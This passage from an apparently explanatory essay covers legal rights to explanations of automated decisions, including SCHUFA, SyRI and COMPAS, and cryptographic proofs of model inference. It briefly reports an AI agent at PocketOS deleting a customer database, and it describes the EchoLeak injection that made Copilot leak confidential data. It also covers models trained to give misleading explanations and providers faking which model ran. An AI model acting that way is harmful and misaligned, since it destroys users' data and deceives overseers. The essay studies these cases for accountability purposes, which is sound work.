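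For the refused loan applicant, in camera review could work well. The bank would give the judge its formula and software. The judge, or an expert, could recompute her score of 4, compare it with the threshold of 5, and look for a hidden filter by district. The applicant might then learn that the formula was the real one without learning the weights. But the bank must give the judge the software it really used. If it supplied only the formula, the judge would know no more about the filter than the applicant does.

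The Vienna court had also asked what rights CK should have if only a judge could see the material. The Court of Justice left this to a case-by-case balance. This leaves a gap, because someone who can't see the evidence can't tell the judge which parts to examine. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, by contrast, the EU's trade secrets directive lets a court restrict secret documents to a small group of people, but the group must include at least one person from each side as well as their lawyers.

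An American criminal case shows why it can help to let the other side's expert examine secret code. New York City's forensic laboratory had written a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to estimate how likely it was that a mixed DNA sample contained a suspect's DNA. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to give the source code to a defence expert, who had to keep it confidential. He found a function that discarded some of the data under certain conditions and that the laboratory had left out of its published account of the program. The laboratory maintained that its results were sound. A judge reading the code alone would be very unlikely to have found the function, and a summary written by the laboratory might well have omitted it.

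### The SCHUFA judgments

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, compares people's records with those of similar groups to estimate how likely they are to meet their financial obligations. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, treated SCHUFA's formula as a trade secret. According to Blasek (2025), the protection also covered the weights and how SCHUFA formed its comparison groups.

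*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes what happened to people who could not get a loan, a phone contract or a flat. The bank referred them to SCHUFA, which replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the bank's choice depends heavily on it. But a refused customer still had to prove that the bank had relied heavily on the score, and the bank held the evidence.

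On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court decided four cases brought by people who had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter listing the scores it had supplied about them to its customers over the previous year, along with risk ratings for each type of data. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell them more. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the Federal Court sent the cases back to Dresden.

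*SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reported the outcome as a decision in favour of the data collectors, and SCHUFA celebrated. Two days later, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) described the full written reasons, which are much less favourable to the company. Both descriptions are fair. SCHUFA has to explain only the scores that were decisive for something important, such as the refusal of a contract. For those scores, it must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against one another. It can't avoid this duty by making a general claim that the explanation would reveal a protected algorithm.

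The Dresden court must decide how much detail the explanation needs, although the Federal Court has already held that the 2023 letters would not be enough. For the bank's loan rule, the relative weights are 2, −3 and 1, which is almost the whole secret. SCHUFA's types are broader, such as past payment defaults, recent credit activity and the length of a person's credit history. An explanation at that level would probably reveal much less to a rival.

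The judges also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. A customer only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed soon after. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule". According to Rijo, the court named six regional appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

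Timing alone is weak evidence of a cause. The bank may have refused a customer because she forgot to attach a payslip, for example. But the bank knows why it refused her and SCHUFA can ask it, while the customer can only guess. The presumption therefore puts the burden on the side that can get the records. In the Horizon cases, the English presumption that computers work correctly put the burden on the subpostmasters, who lacked access to the records.

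Hubrig objects that, under the ruling, people must lose a loan or a flat before they may find out how SCHUFA weighs their data, so the right to know only helps them limit the damage afterwards. The objection is strong for anyone who wants to correct a misleading score before applying. It matters less for exposing a hidden criterion, because that requires comparing a refused customer with a successful one who has the same record, and the successful customer can still ask for her own data and scores.

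SCHUFA calculates a "base score" for consumers who ask about themselves, while the scores it sends to banks vary by industry. Rijo reports that the court also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the base score, which is the one people can see most easily.

The cases concern a scoring model that SCHUFA began replacing in spring 2026 with a score based on twelve published criteria. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November. The rulings remain important because they interpret the GDPR, which also applies to the new score and to other companies.

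### An order with exact instructions

Dresden could use a more precise order as its model. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, considered the case of a woman who had repeatedly applied for loans of around €3,000 and been refused, usually without being given a reason. The judge went through SCHUFA's list of enquiries with her and concluded that a refusal had followed 19 of them.

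The court ordered SCHUFA to state, for each of these scores, which items of her data it had used and what the score would have been without each item. The refused loan applicant's score, for instance, was 4. It would have been 0 without her income, 7 without her debt, and 1 without her years at the address. She could see that her debt had lowered her score by 3 points and that she would have received the loan without it.

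The judge also anticipated that this method could overlook items that affect the score. Suppose a scoring program deducts the same number of points for one missed payment as for several. If a customer has missed two, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so neither seems to matter. The court therefore told SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually and to give the score with the whole group removed.

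This remedy is concrete enough for a customer to use, and someone with access to the software can check it by rerunning the calculation. But it reveals some of what SCHUFA keeps secret, because the applicant could work out the bank's three weights from these changes, as she could from an attribution. Many credit scores instead assign a fixed number of points to each range of values, so one person's letter reveals only the points for the ranges she falls into. A rival would need letters from many people to work out the rest.

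LG Bayreuth rejected the trade secrecy defence and awarded the woman €3,000 for the distress of being unable to get credit. However, the court refused her requests to stop SCHUFA's automated scoring of her, and she had to pay three-quarters of the costs even though she had won an explanation.

### Secrecy to prevent gaming

Governments have fewer competitors than companies do, so they tend to defend secrecy on other grounds. The Netherlands used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from many public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. When civil rights groups sued, the state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, saying that if it did, citizens could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection.

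In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges objected that nobody outside the government could check the system. The state did not tell people that SyRI had flagged them, and it had not given the court enough information to verify even the state's own description of the technology. The court did not have to reject the fear that people would game the system to reach this ruling. The government did not appeal.

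The ruling might still allow a fraud agency to keep an indicator from the public while showing it to a judge or an independent inspector, particularly if the indicator is easy to fake. Much of SyRI's data came from official records, which are harder to manipulate than the answers on an application form. The state withheld everything, even from the court, and so lost the chance to argue that particular indicators deserved protection.

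In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly ordered a private company, Uber, to explain its decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged them for possible fraud. Uber said that people had reviewed the decisions, but the court described this review as little more than symbolic.

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to disclose the source code of a program called BOSCO. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for public transparency, had asked for the code after finding that BOSCO refused discounts on electricity bills to some people who were entitled to them. The government had cited copyright and security. This is the strongest of the European rulings, but it concerned code that the state owned and used to apply a public law. It does not follow that a bank would have to publish its software.

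### American courts and credit notices

U.S. courts have mostly approached the problem through due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure when the government takes away someone's liberty or property. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis at high risk of reoffending. Its maker kept secret how the program weighed the factors behind that rating.

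The court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could check the information behind his score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the score had not determined his sentence. It required future reports to carry warnings, including one that the maker had not disclosed how the program weighs its factors.

Both reasons are open to doubt. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, but nobody could test this counterfactual claim about his own reasoning. Checking the inputs is also less useful without knowing how they affect the score. In 2016, a New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an almost perfect record, after he received a poor COMPAS score. He found that prison staff had answered one of the questions about him wrongly. Without knowing how COMPAS weighted the answers, he could not show the board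 how much the mistake had mattered.

The Houston Federation of Teachers had more success in May 2017. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program by the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher adds to pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept the equations and code secret, and the district did not check the scores itself.

The federal court refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim, because they had no meaningful way to show that a score was wrong. The district had also explained that correcting one teacher's data would require rerunning the analysis for all of its teachers, which was expensive and might change everyone else's score. If the policy was unlawful, the judge wrote, the remedy would be to overturn it while "leaving the trade secrets intact". The parties settled that October, and the district agreed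 not to fire teachers based on scores they could not verify.

Under the judge's remedy, SAS could keep its method secret, but Houston could not dismiss teachers on the basis of the scores it produced. Companies like to treat the right to secrecy and the right to act on secret scores as one question. The remedy's weakness is that a teacher who wins this way may keep her job without ever learning whether her score was right or what lowered it.

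Due process does not bind private lenders, but a federal rule called Regulation B requires them to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal, or to tell her that she can ask for them. A lender may not just say that her score was too low, and the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The rule has no general exception for trade secrets.

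However, the rule requires so little explanation that it hardly threatens trade secrets. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

The commentary lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons they give for a refusal. They may compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. A refused woman's income seems to be the problem if she is compared with a man who only just passed and has more income but the same debt, whereas her debt seems to be the problem if the average applicant earns 2, owes nothing and has lived at the same address for 3 years. The lender could comply by naming either one. If it used a credit bureau's score, another federal law requires it to disclose the score and the main factors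 behind it, which helps her find a wrong entry but does not give her the weights.

### What European statutes add

Several newer EU laws deal with parts of the problem that the GDPR leaves open. They apply from different dates and place duties on different companies.

| Law | Applies from | Who has the duty | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | 25 May 2018 | The company that makes the automated decision, including a credit bureau whose score is decisive | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
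| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | 20 November 2026 | The lender | An explanation of the credit assessment and a review by a human |
| Product Liability Directive, Articles 9 and 10 | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer or another defendant | Relevant evidence once her claim is plausible, and sometimes a presumption in her favour |
| AI Act, Article 86 | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 | The deployer of a high-risk system | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

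The Consumer Credit Directive closes a gap in the GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions apply only if the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. A lender could try to escape those rules by having an employee approve each refusal. The directive gives applicants rights whenever the credit assessment involved automated processing of personal data. They can give their own view, request a review, and ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks.

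The duty to explain falls on the lender, which may have bought the score from a bureau and may know very little about how it was produced. Lenders will need contracts requiring bureaus to explain their scores, or they will start sending customers back to SCHUFA, though customers can now pursue both the lender and the bureau.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that deployers base on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments did not directly postpone Article 86, but a claim based on it today would probably fail, because the provisions that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed.

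The article will add less for loan applicants than its title, a "right to explanation", suggests. It applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. It requires a deployer to describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which the deployer could often do without knowing what caused the system's output. A scoring rule written entirely by a manager, as the bank's might be, is probably not an AI system under the Act, though the GDPR still covers it.

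The Product Liability Directive covers harm caused by defective products, which now expressly include software. An injured person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may see a document. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters because a file of a billion model weights would be unintelligible by itself.

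If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. Had such a rule applied to the Florida crash, Tesla would have had a strong reason to search harder for the missing data. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions and will usually have the best evidence for doing so.

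This penalizes secrecy without forcing anyone to publish a model. It also lets a person win compensation without a complete causal account, which the experiments with full access suggest may be impossible to get for a large AI model. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It would not cover a refused loan or the loss of PocketOS's customer database. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk AI for other kinds of claim, including discrimination.

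### Explanation or justification

Most of these laws require some kind of explanation, but scholars disagree about whether that is what people need. In 2025, Kolářová and Schmude called for justifications in addition to explanations. Górski went further in 2026, arguing that technical explanations do not meet legal needs and that justification should replace them.

A justification gives reasons why a decision was right. The bank might tell the refused applicant that borrowers with more debt default more often in its records, and that a weight of −3 reflects the size of the difference. She could reply that the records are ten years old or leave out people like her. She could not dispute an attribution of −3 for debt, because it is true.

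The rulings give Górski some support. SyRI's opponents won without learning what was in the risk model, and Houston's teachers got their settlement without an explanation of any score. The Court of Appeal quashed the subpostmasters' convictions without tracing each shortfall to a fault. In each case, the public body could not justify relying on a result that the people affected had no fair way to challenge, and no attribution method would have changed that.

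Replacing explanations entirely with justifications would be a mistake. A bank that secretly refuses everyone from one district could justify refusing a man from there by citing his debt. The debt may even be a good reason, but it isn't why the bank refused him, and a discrimination claim can depend on that difference. Under the EU Court's phrase "actually applied" and the American phrase "actually considered or scored", an explanation must give the factors that produced the result. Companies might also welcome a duty to justify, since they could meet it without disclosing anything about the model.

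Sovrano and colleagues took the opposite approach to Górski's and scored technical methods against the explanation duties in the AI Act. Their scores are more useful to a company choosing software than a general complaint about technical explanations. But the scores measure qualities such as stability, and a court could find a perfectly stable explanation useless to the person who received it.

Courts and regulators have favored different forms of explanation. The EU Court suggested counterfactuals, the Bayreuth judge asked what the score would be without each item, and the American commentary recommends comparisons with other applicants. None of them relied on experiments with the people who would receive the explanation. The EU Court's choice is the oddest, because the court held that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people contest a decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues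 proved that counterfactuals give them little ground for doing so.

Starting from the complaint would make more sense. An applicant who suspects a typing error needs the data the bank used. If she suspects a hidden criterion, she needs other people's decisions or an inspector who can see the software. If she thinks counting debt three times over is unfair, the bank should have to justify that weight. A justification is almost worthless to someone injured by a faulty product, because the manufacturer may have had excellent reasons for a design that still hurt her.

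## Cryptographic proofs: what they can certify and what they cost

A judge who inspects the bank's formula in private learns little if the bank shows her a formula it doesn't use. Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer relied on the same freedom to switch rules, since he could invent a new one for each person he turned away. Cryptography can remove that freedom while keeping the rule secret. The bank first makes a cryptographic commitment to its rule, then sends each decision with a proof that the decision follows from that rule.

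### Committing to the loan rule

A commitment is like a sealed envelope that the bank leaves in a public place. Yadav and colleagues describe it as hiding, meaning nobody can work out the contents from the fingerprint, and binding, meaning the bank can't find other contents with the same fingerprint.

The bank could use a hash function, which turns any data into a short number, called a fingerprint, and which nobody can run backwards. But the bank's rule is so short that a rival could hash every plausible set of weights until one matched. The bank therefore adds a long random number to the rule before hashing it. If a court later demands the rule, the bank hands over the weights and the random number, and the judge recomputes the fingerprint. If it matches the original, she knows this is the rule the bank committed to.

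With another type of commitment, the applicant can check her score without seeing the weights. A toy version keeps only the remainder of each number after division by 23. To commit to a weight w, the bank picks a secret random number r and publishes the remainder of 2^w × 3^r. If it picks 2, 5 and 3 for its weights of 2, −3 and 1, the fingerprints are 13, 16 and 8. (For the negative weight it uses 3 in place of 2^(−3), because 3 × 2^3 leaves a remainder of 1.)

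Multiplying fingerprints adds the weights inside them. The refused applicant has an income of 2, a debt of 1 and 3 years at her address, so she multiplies two copies of the first fingerprint, one of the second and three of the third. The product, 13 × 13 × 16 × 8 × 8 × 8, leaves a remainder of 9, which is a fingerprint of her score. The bank then tells her the score, 4, and the matching total of its random numbers, 2 × 2 + 5 + 3 × 3 = 18. She finds that 2^4 × 3^18 also leaves a remainder of 9, so 4 is her score under the committed weights.

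With numbers this small, the bank could still cheat by claiming a score of 3 and a total of 3, since 2^3 × 3^3 also leaves 9. Real systems use numbers too large for anyone to find such a coincidence by searching.

The applicant now knows her score, which gives her one equation in the weights. Three applicants with different enough figures could pool their scores and solve for all three weights. To prevent this, the bank has to prove that her score was too low without revealing it.

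### Proving a refusal without showing the score

This requires a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The bank first writes its calculation as equations between secret numbers. In one equation, the score equals twice the income weight, plus the debt weight, plus three times the weight for years.

The other equations restrict the score to at most 4, assuming whole-number scores and a threshold of 5. The bank subtracts the score from 4 and writes the result as a short row of binary digits. For each digit d, it adds the equation d × (d − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. A score of 5 would give −1, which these digits cannot represent.

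The bank commits to every number in these equations, including the intermediate results. The applicant then sends the bank a random number for each equation. The bank multiplies the error in each equation by its random number, adds up the results, and shows that the total is zero. If any equation fails, the total can be zero only by luck, and the chance of that is negligible when the random numbers are drawn from a large enough range. The applicant checks the total using the fingerprints, and the bank mixes extra random numbers into its answers so that they reveal nothing about the secret numbers.

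The bank usually computes the random numbers itself by hashing its own commitments, instead of waiting for the applicant to send them. It can't predict which numbers the hash will produce. The finished proof is a single file that anyone can check.

This defeats the bouncer's trick in its original form. The man from the excluded district has a score of 5, so the bank can't prove that his score is at most 4. The bank could still build the filter into the program before committing to it, but an inspector with access to the program could then find the filter.

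The protection works only if everyone sees the same fingerprint. Otherwise, the bank could commit to a separate rule for each district. The statement that the bank proves must also include the applicant's figures, so that she can notice if a clerk typed 2 instead of 3. The proof covers only the calculation, so it does not cover an employee's decision to overrule the program.

### A proof for an explanation

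An explanation needs its own proof because a bank can decide honestly and still send a misleading letter about the decision. Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof, which proves that a LIME explanation was computed correctly. The number and arrangement of the model's units are public, but the bank commits to the weights without revealing them. It also commits to LIME's settings or publishes them, so it can't adjust the neighbourhood size for each customer.

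LIME needs randomly chosen neighbours, and a bank that chose them alone could keep redrawing them until the explanation looked harmless. In ExpProof, the bank first commits to a random number and the applicant then sends another. A hash function turns the sum of the two into the list of neighbours, so neither side can control the choice. The bank computes the model's output for each neighbour and proves that these outputs are correct. It also proves that each of the weights, which decline with distance, appears in a table computed in advance, because exponentials are awkward to write as equations.

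LIME's last step searches for the linear rule with the smallest error, including the penalty on its coefficients. Repeating the search inside a proof would take a lot of computation, so the bank searches outside the proof and proves only that its rule's error is close to the smallest possible. The search problem has a partner problem, called the dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a lower limit on the error of every possible rule. Suppose the bank's rule has an error of 10.02 and the bank supplies a dual solution with the value 10.00. No rule can have an error below 10.00, so the bank's rule is within 0.02 of the best one.

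Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on one income dataset and two credit datasets with 14 to 23 inputs. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, the random forests had five or six trees, and each explanation used 300 neighbours. For the networks with standard LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce on a server with 64 processors and 0.12 seconds to check, and its size was 13 kilobytes. The variant that first searches for an applicant with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes. The proof software required converting the networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced their accuracy by about one percentage point.

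These computing requirements are low enough for lending. At 1.5 minutes per proof, one such server could produce proofs for 960 refusals a day, and the applicant needs only software that checks a small file. Most applicants would probably leave the checking to a consumer organisation, which could check proofs in bulk without sending any test applications.

The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the decision and the explanation already reveal, but the explanation can reveal a lot. For the bank's linear rule, LIME can return weights close to 2, −3 and 1, and a rival would then know from the proof that he had copied the right numbers.

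ExpProof also can't stop a bank from adding a reward to its model's training that teaches the model to give harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this requires a proof of the training itself. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model) takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as running the step. Even a complete proof would show only that the bank followed its training recipe, so someone would still have to check the recipe for the added reward.

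Another type of proof, which requires less computation, shows that a finished model performs as claimed on examples chosen by an auditor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that such a proof took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token challenge. But a model can pass a performance test even if it has learned to produce outputs that hide how it reached them.

### Proving a language model's answer

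A provider could use the same approach to prove that an answer came from the model it committed to. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider proves each layer of the network separately and makes a fingerprint of the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The fingerprint of each layer's output must match the fingerprint of the next layer's input, so the provider can't replace a layer in the middle. For a model with 12 layers, the proofs total about 83 kilobytes.

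Producing a proof takes much longer than producing the answer. Wang projects about 14 minutes for the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, if one processor proves the layers one after another. He intends the method for audits and for medical, legal or regulatory decisions, where a wait of minutes is acceptable, and not for live conversation.

Xia and colleagues collected the costs that developers of such systems have reported. The table converts them to seconds of proving time per token.

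| System | Model | Seconds per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 | One graphics processor |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.68 | Server without graphics processors |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 0.34–0.47 | Servers without graphics processors |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.69–0.94 | Servers without graphics processors |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 | Server without graphics processors |
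| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 | One newer graphics processor |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing the rows directly, because the systems differ in hardware, security level, number format and text length. The zkLLM figure is for reading a prompt, while zkAgent's is for generating text. Xia and colleagues had to infer zkGPT's input length, and Attestable's figure comes from a company blog post. They also ran the public zkLLM code, and proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice the time zkLLM's developers had reported for a larger model.

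They also found that the version of the zkLLM code they were testing did not tie the weights to the claim, so it still accepted a proof after someone changed only the weights. The fault was in the software, not the mathematics, but a customer relying on that software would have had no protection against a swapped model.

### Why proving is slow

AI chips are fast because they calculate with short, rounded numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Proofs require exact arithmetic with remainders, as in the toy example, and many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. A chip has to break each multiplication of such numbers into many smaller ones.

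A proof must also account for every intermediate result, whereas an ordinary calculation can discard most of them. In an example from Xia and colleagues, the proof software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model. This fits on a single graphics processor only because the software handles one layer at a time. The provider must fingerprint all this data and keep moving it in and out of memory, so proofs are slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proofs for a 16-token text took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger version.

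Newer systems have reduced the overhead. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, say a full proof usually takes a thousand times as much computation as the original calculation, or more. *Sable* (November 2026) reports 41 to 50 times, or 92 seconds for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Song describes FlashProve, a system that proved a model with 400 billion parameters in about 72 times the time needed to read the prompt. A model's size alone no longer rules out a proof, but if proving each answer took 50 times as much computation as producing it, a provider that proved every answer would need additional computing power equal to about 50 times what it already uses.

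Many systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses integers, while customers get answers from a version that uses rounded decimals. Song cites an earlier system whose integer version chose the same next token as the original only about 85 percent of the time. If the two versions choose differently, an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave.

### Checking random pieces

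Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, lets the provider run its normal software. After completing the answer, the provider commits to a record of the calculation, then proves only randomly chosen pieces of it. A piece passes if its result lies within the rounding error that the hardware could have caused.

If a fraction s of the pieces is bad, one random check misses them with probability 1 − s, and k checks all miss with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of detection is therefore 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s = 0.1 and k = 50, that is about 99.5 percent. If only one piece in a hundred is bad, 50 checks find at least one about 40 percent of the time.

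A detection rate of 99.5 percent isn't enough when the provider computes the random choices by hashing its own commitment. It could change a random number in the commitment, get a new selection of pieces, and repeat until the selection avoided the bad ones, which would take only about 200 attempts on average. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, about 18 billion billion, and requires the chance of any success to stay below one in a trillion. With the default settings, this takes 105 checks in each of three groups, which cover the reading of the prompt, the generation of the answer and the choice of tokens. If an outsider supplies the random numbers after the provider has committed, 51 checks per group give a weaker guarantee of about one in a million.

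The default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation in a group is bad, or at least half of the generated tokens break the rule for choosing tokens. A provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth would require 2,073 checks instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving.

Song chose these thresholds to catch providers that save money, since using a cheaper model or coarser weights makes nearly every piece bad. The thresholds are reasonable for that purpose but much less suitable for a person affected by the output, because changing "approved" to "refused" may take a single token, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee.

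A bad piece must also be defined carefully. In one test, a model skipped every other layer and reported zeros for the skipped layers, which saved 38 percent of the computation. Zero times any weight is zero, so nearly all the pieces looked correct, and the original accounting classed only 0.011 percent as bad. Fifty checks would have detected this about once in 180 attempts. Song now also counts a piece as bad if the steps it depends on are bad, which raised the bad share on the same run to 98.7 percent.

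Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, is the largest model for which Song reports a proof of a whole answer with the intended number of checks. With 153 checks, the proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, filled 8 megabytes, and took 10.8 seconds to verify. Including preparation, the work took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. An earlier run with all 315 checks took more than an hour for a conversation of 152 tokens. The test on a model with 4 billion parameters used only six checks, and the test on one with 30 billion covered a single component and revealed some of the weights. FlashProve-Next is therefore far from proving answers from the models that most people use.

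A provider could reduce the computation needed by proving only some answers. A proof takes about 100 times as much computation as the answer itself, so proving one answer in a hundred would roughly double the total. An outsider would have to choose which answers to prove after the provider had committed to all of them. Otherwise, the provider could cheat whenever it didn't expect a check.

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the computation further by giving up some secrecy. Their provider commits to the output of every unit in the network. The checker then picks one unit in the last layer, recalculates its value from the units that feed into it, picks one of those, and continues back to the input. She follows a whole path because a substituted model's values often differ from the promised model's only in the later layers, so checking a single random unit could easily miss the substitution. In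 tests that included the language model Llama-2-7B, proving took milliseconds instead of minutes. The method detects models that behave very differently from the promised one, but it shows the checker some of the model's internal values and gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof. It could therefore suit a customer less than a regulator who may see such values anyway. Trusted hardware also takes less computation than a full proof, but it requires trust in the chip's maker.

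### Whose weights?

Gong, Liu and Li (2026) write in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that "proof of correct inference is not proof of large-model execution". A proof shows that the provider holds some weights that match its commitment and produce the given answer from the given question, but it does not show that they are the weights of the advertised model.

In the loan example, a bank might advertise a rule with ten inputs, then commit to one in which seven of the weights are zero. Every proof would be valid, even though every decision would depend on only three inputs. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can similarly declare a large language model, commit to weights that make it behave exactly like a small one, and pay only to run the small one when answering customers. The proof system works as designed, but the customer is mistaken in treating a valid proof as evidence of the model's size.

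Requiring the provider to prove that its weights aren't zero would take a lot of computation, and Gong and colleagues expect that a dishonest provider could find other weights with the same effect. They suggest adding tests of the model's behaviour or using trusted hardware. The conference reviewers, whose comments appear with the paper, doubted that providers would have a motive to cheat. Customers often judge a model by its answers, so they might notice if a provider greatly exaggerated the model's size, and a small exaggeration might save little money. Gong and colleagues also knew of no company that sold real-time zero-knowledge checking of language models, the kind of service the attack would target.

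For tracing a decision, knowing which model made it matters more than knowing the model's size. If a safety institute tests one model and the provider commits to another, customers will receive valid proofs about a model that nobody tested. The institute can prevent this by computing the model's fingerprint itself from the weights it examined and publishing it with its results. Anyone can do the same for a model with public weights. For a secret model that no outsider has inspected, the fingerprint shows only that the provider is still using whatever model it committed to.

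That alone would help someone who gets an odd answer. FlashProve-Next's public identifier covers the weights, the number format and the hidden instructions. If xAI had used such a system in May 2025, the change to Grok's system prompt would have required a new identifier. Users could have dated the change without waiting for the company to admit it, although they could not have told from the identifier whether the prompt or the weights had changed.

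### Authentic answers and misleading explanations

Even a perfect proof that took little computing to produce would certify only which computation ran. The refused applicant could be certain that the bank had counted her debt three times and still not know why it did so, or whether it should.

A correctly computed explanation can also be wrong about the model. If the loan rule's deduction for debt rises at a debt of 2, LIME gives an applicant with exactly that debt a misleading weight of about −4. ExpProof would certify this number because LIME returned it, giving her more reason to believe it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a trustworthy explanation must also be faithful, stable and resistant to manipulation, and that their system adds only the ability to verify it.

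A proof could show that a language model's reasoning trace is authentic. This would have helped the investigators at OpenAI, who had to rely on the company's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts. But an authentic trace can still leave out a hint that decided the answer. FlashProve-Next also doesn't cover the summaries that most customers get instead of the trace, because another model may have written them.

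In the PocketOS case, a proof could have established that Claude Opus 4.6 really wrote the confession, but not that the confession was true.

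## Logs, supervised inspection and trusted hardware

Railway, which did not make the PocketOS agent, could confirm part of the agent's confession without cryptography because its own servers had kept an ordinary record of the deletion command. Until cryptographic proofs become practical for long sessions with large models, investigators will depend mostly on records kept by outside companies, on inspectors the provider lets in, and on chips that report which software they ran.

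### What an investigator needs to find

In 2025 researchers reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what an attacker could do. According to Ezell and colleagues, finding out why Copilot followed the instructions would still require the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning trace, and a history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

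They sort such evidence into activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. The activity logs should cover each component separately, including filters and the code that passes text around. The documentation should include a change log for each version. Investigators also need each tool's version, permissions and any errors, as well as its state before and after the agent used it. At PocketOS, one command could do so much damage because of the access token's permissions.

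Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to extend the list to attacks on agents. They add everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, the messages between agents, and the identity the agent used for each tool call. They also want reports to separate what an agent was able to do from what it did. For example, an agent may have had permission to act alone, but a person may have approved the action in question.

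### A flight recorder for robots

Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted a standard for a similar recorder in robots that interact with people. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor readings, commands to the motors, the positions the motors reached, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that this rule conflicts with their hope that a robot could consult the recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?"

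Most of the fields are optional. A record of the robot's activity needs little more than the time and a checksum (a short number calculated from the contents), so a manufacturer could follow the draft without recording any of the robot's decisions or the reasons for them.

The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. That is enough for a crash, which people notice at once, but if an agent stored a malicious instruction in its memory in March and acted on it in June, the record of it storing the instruction would already have been overwritten.

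### Six months of logs

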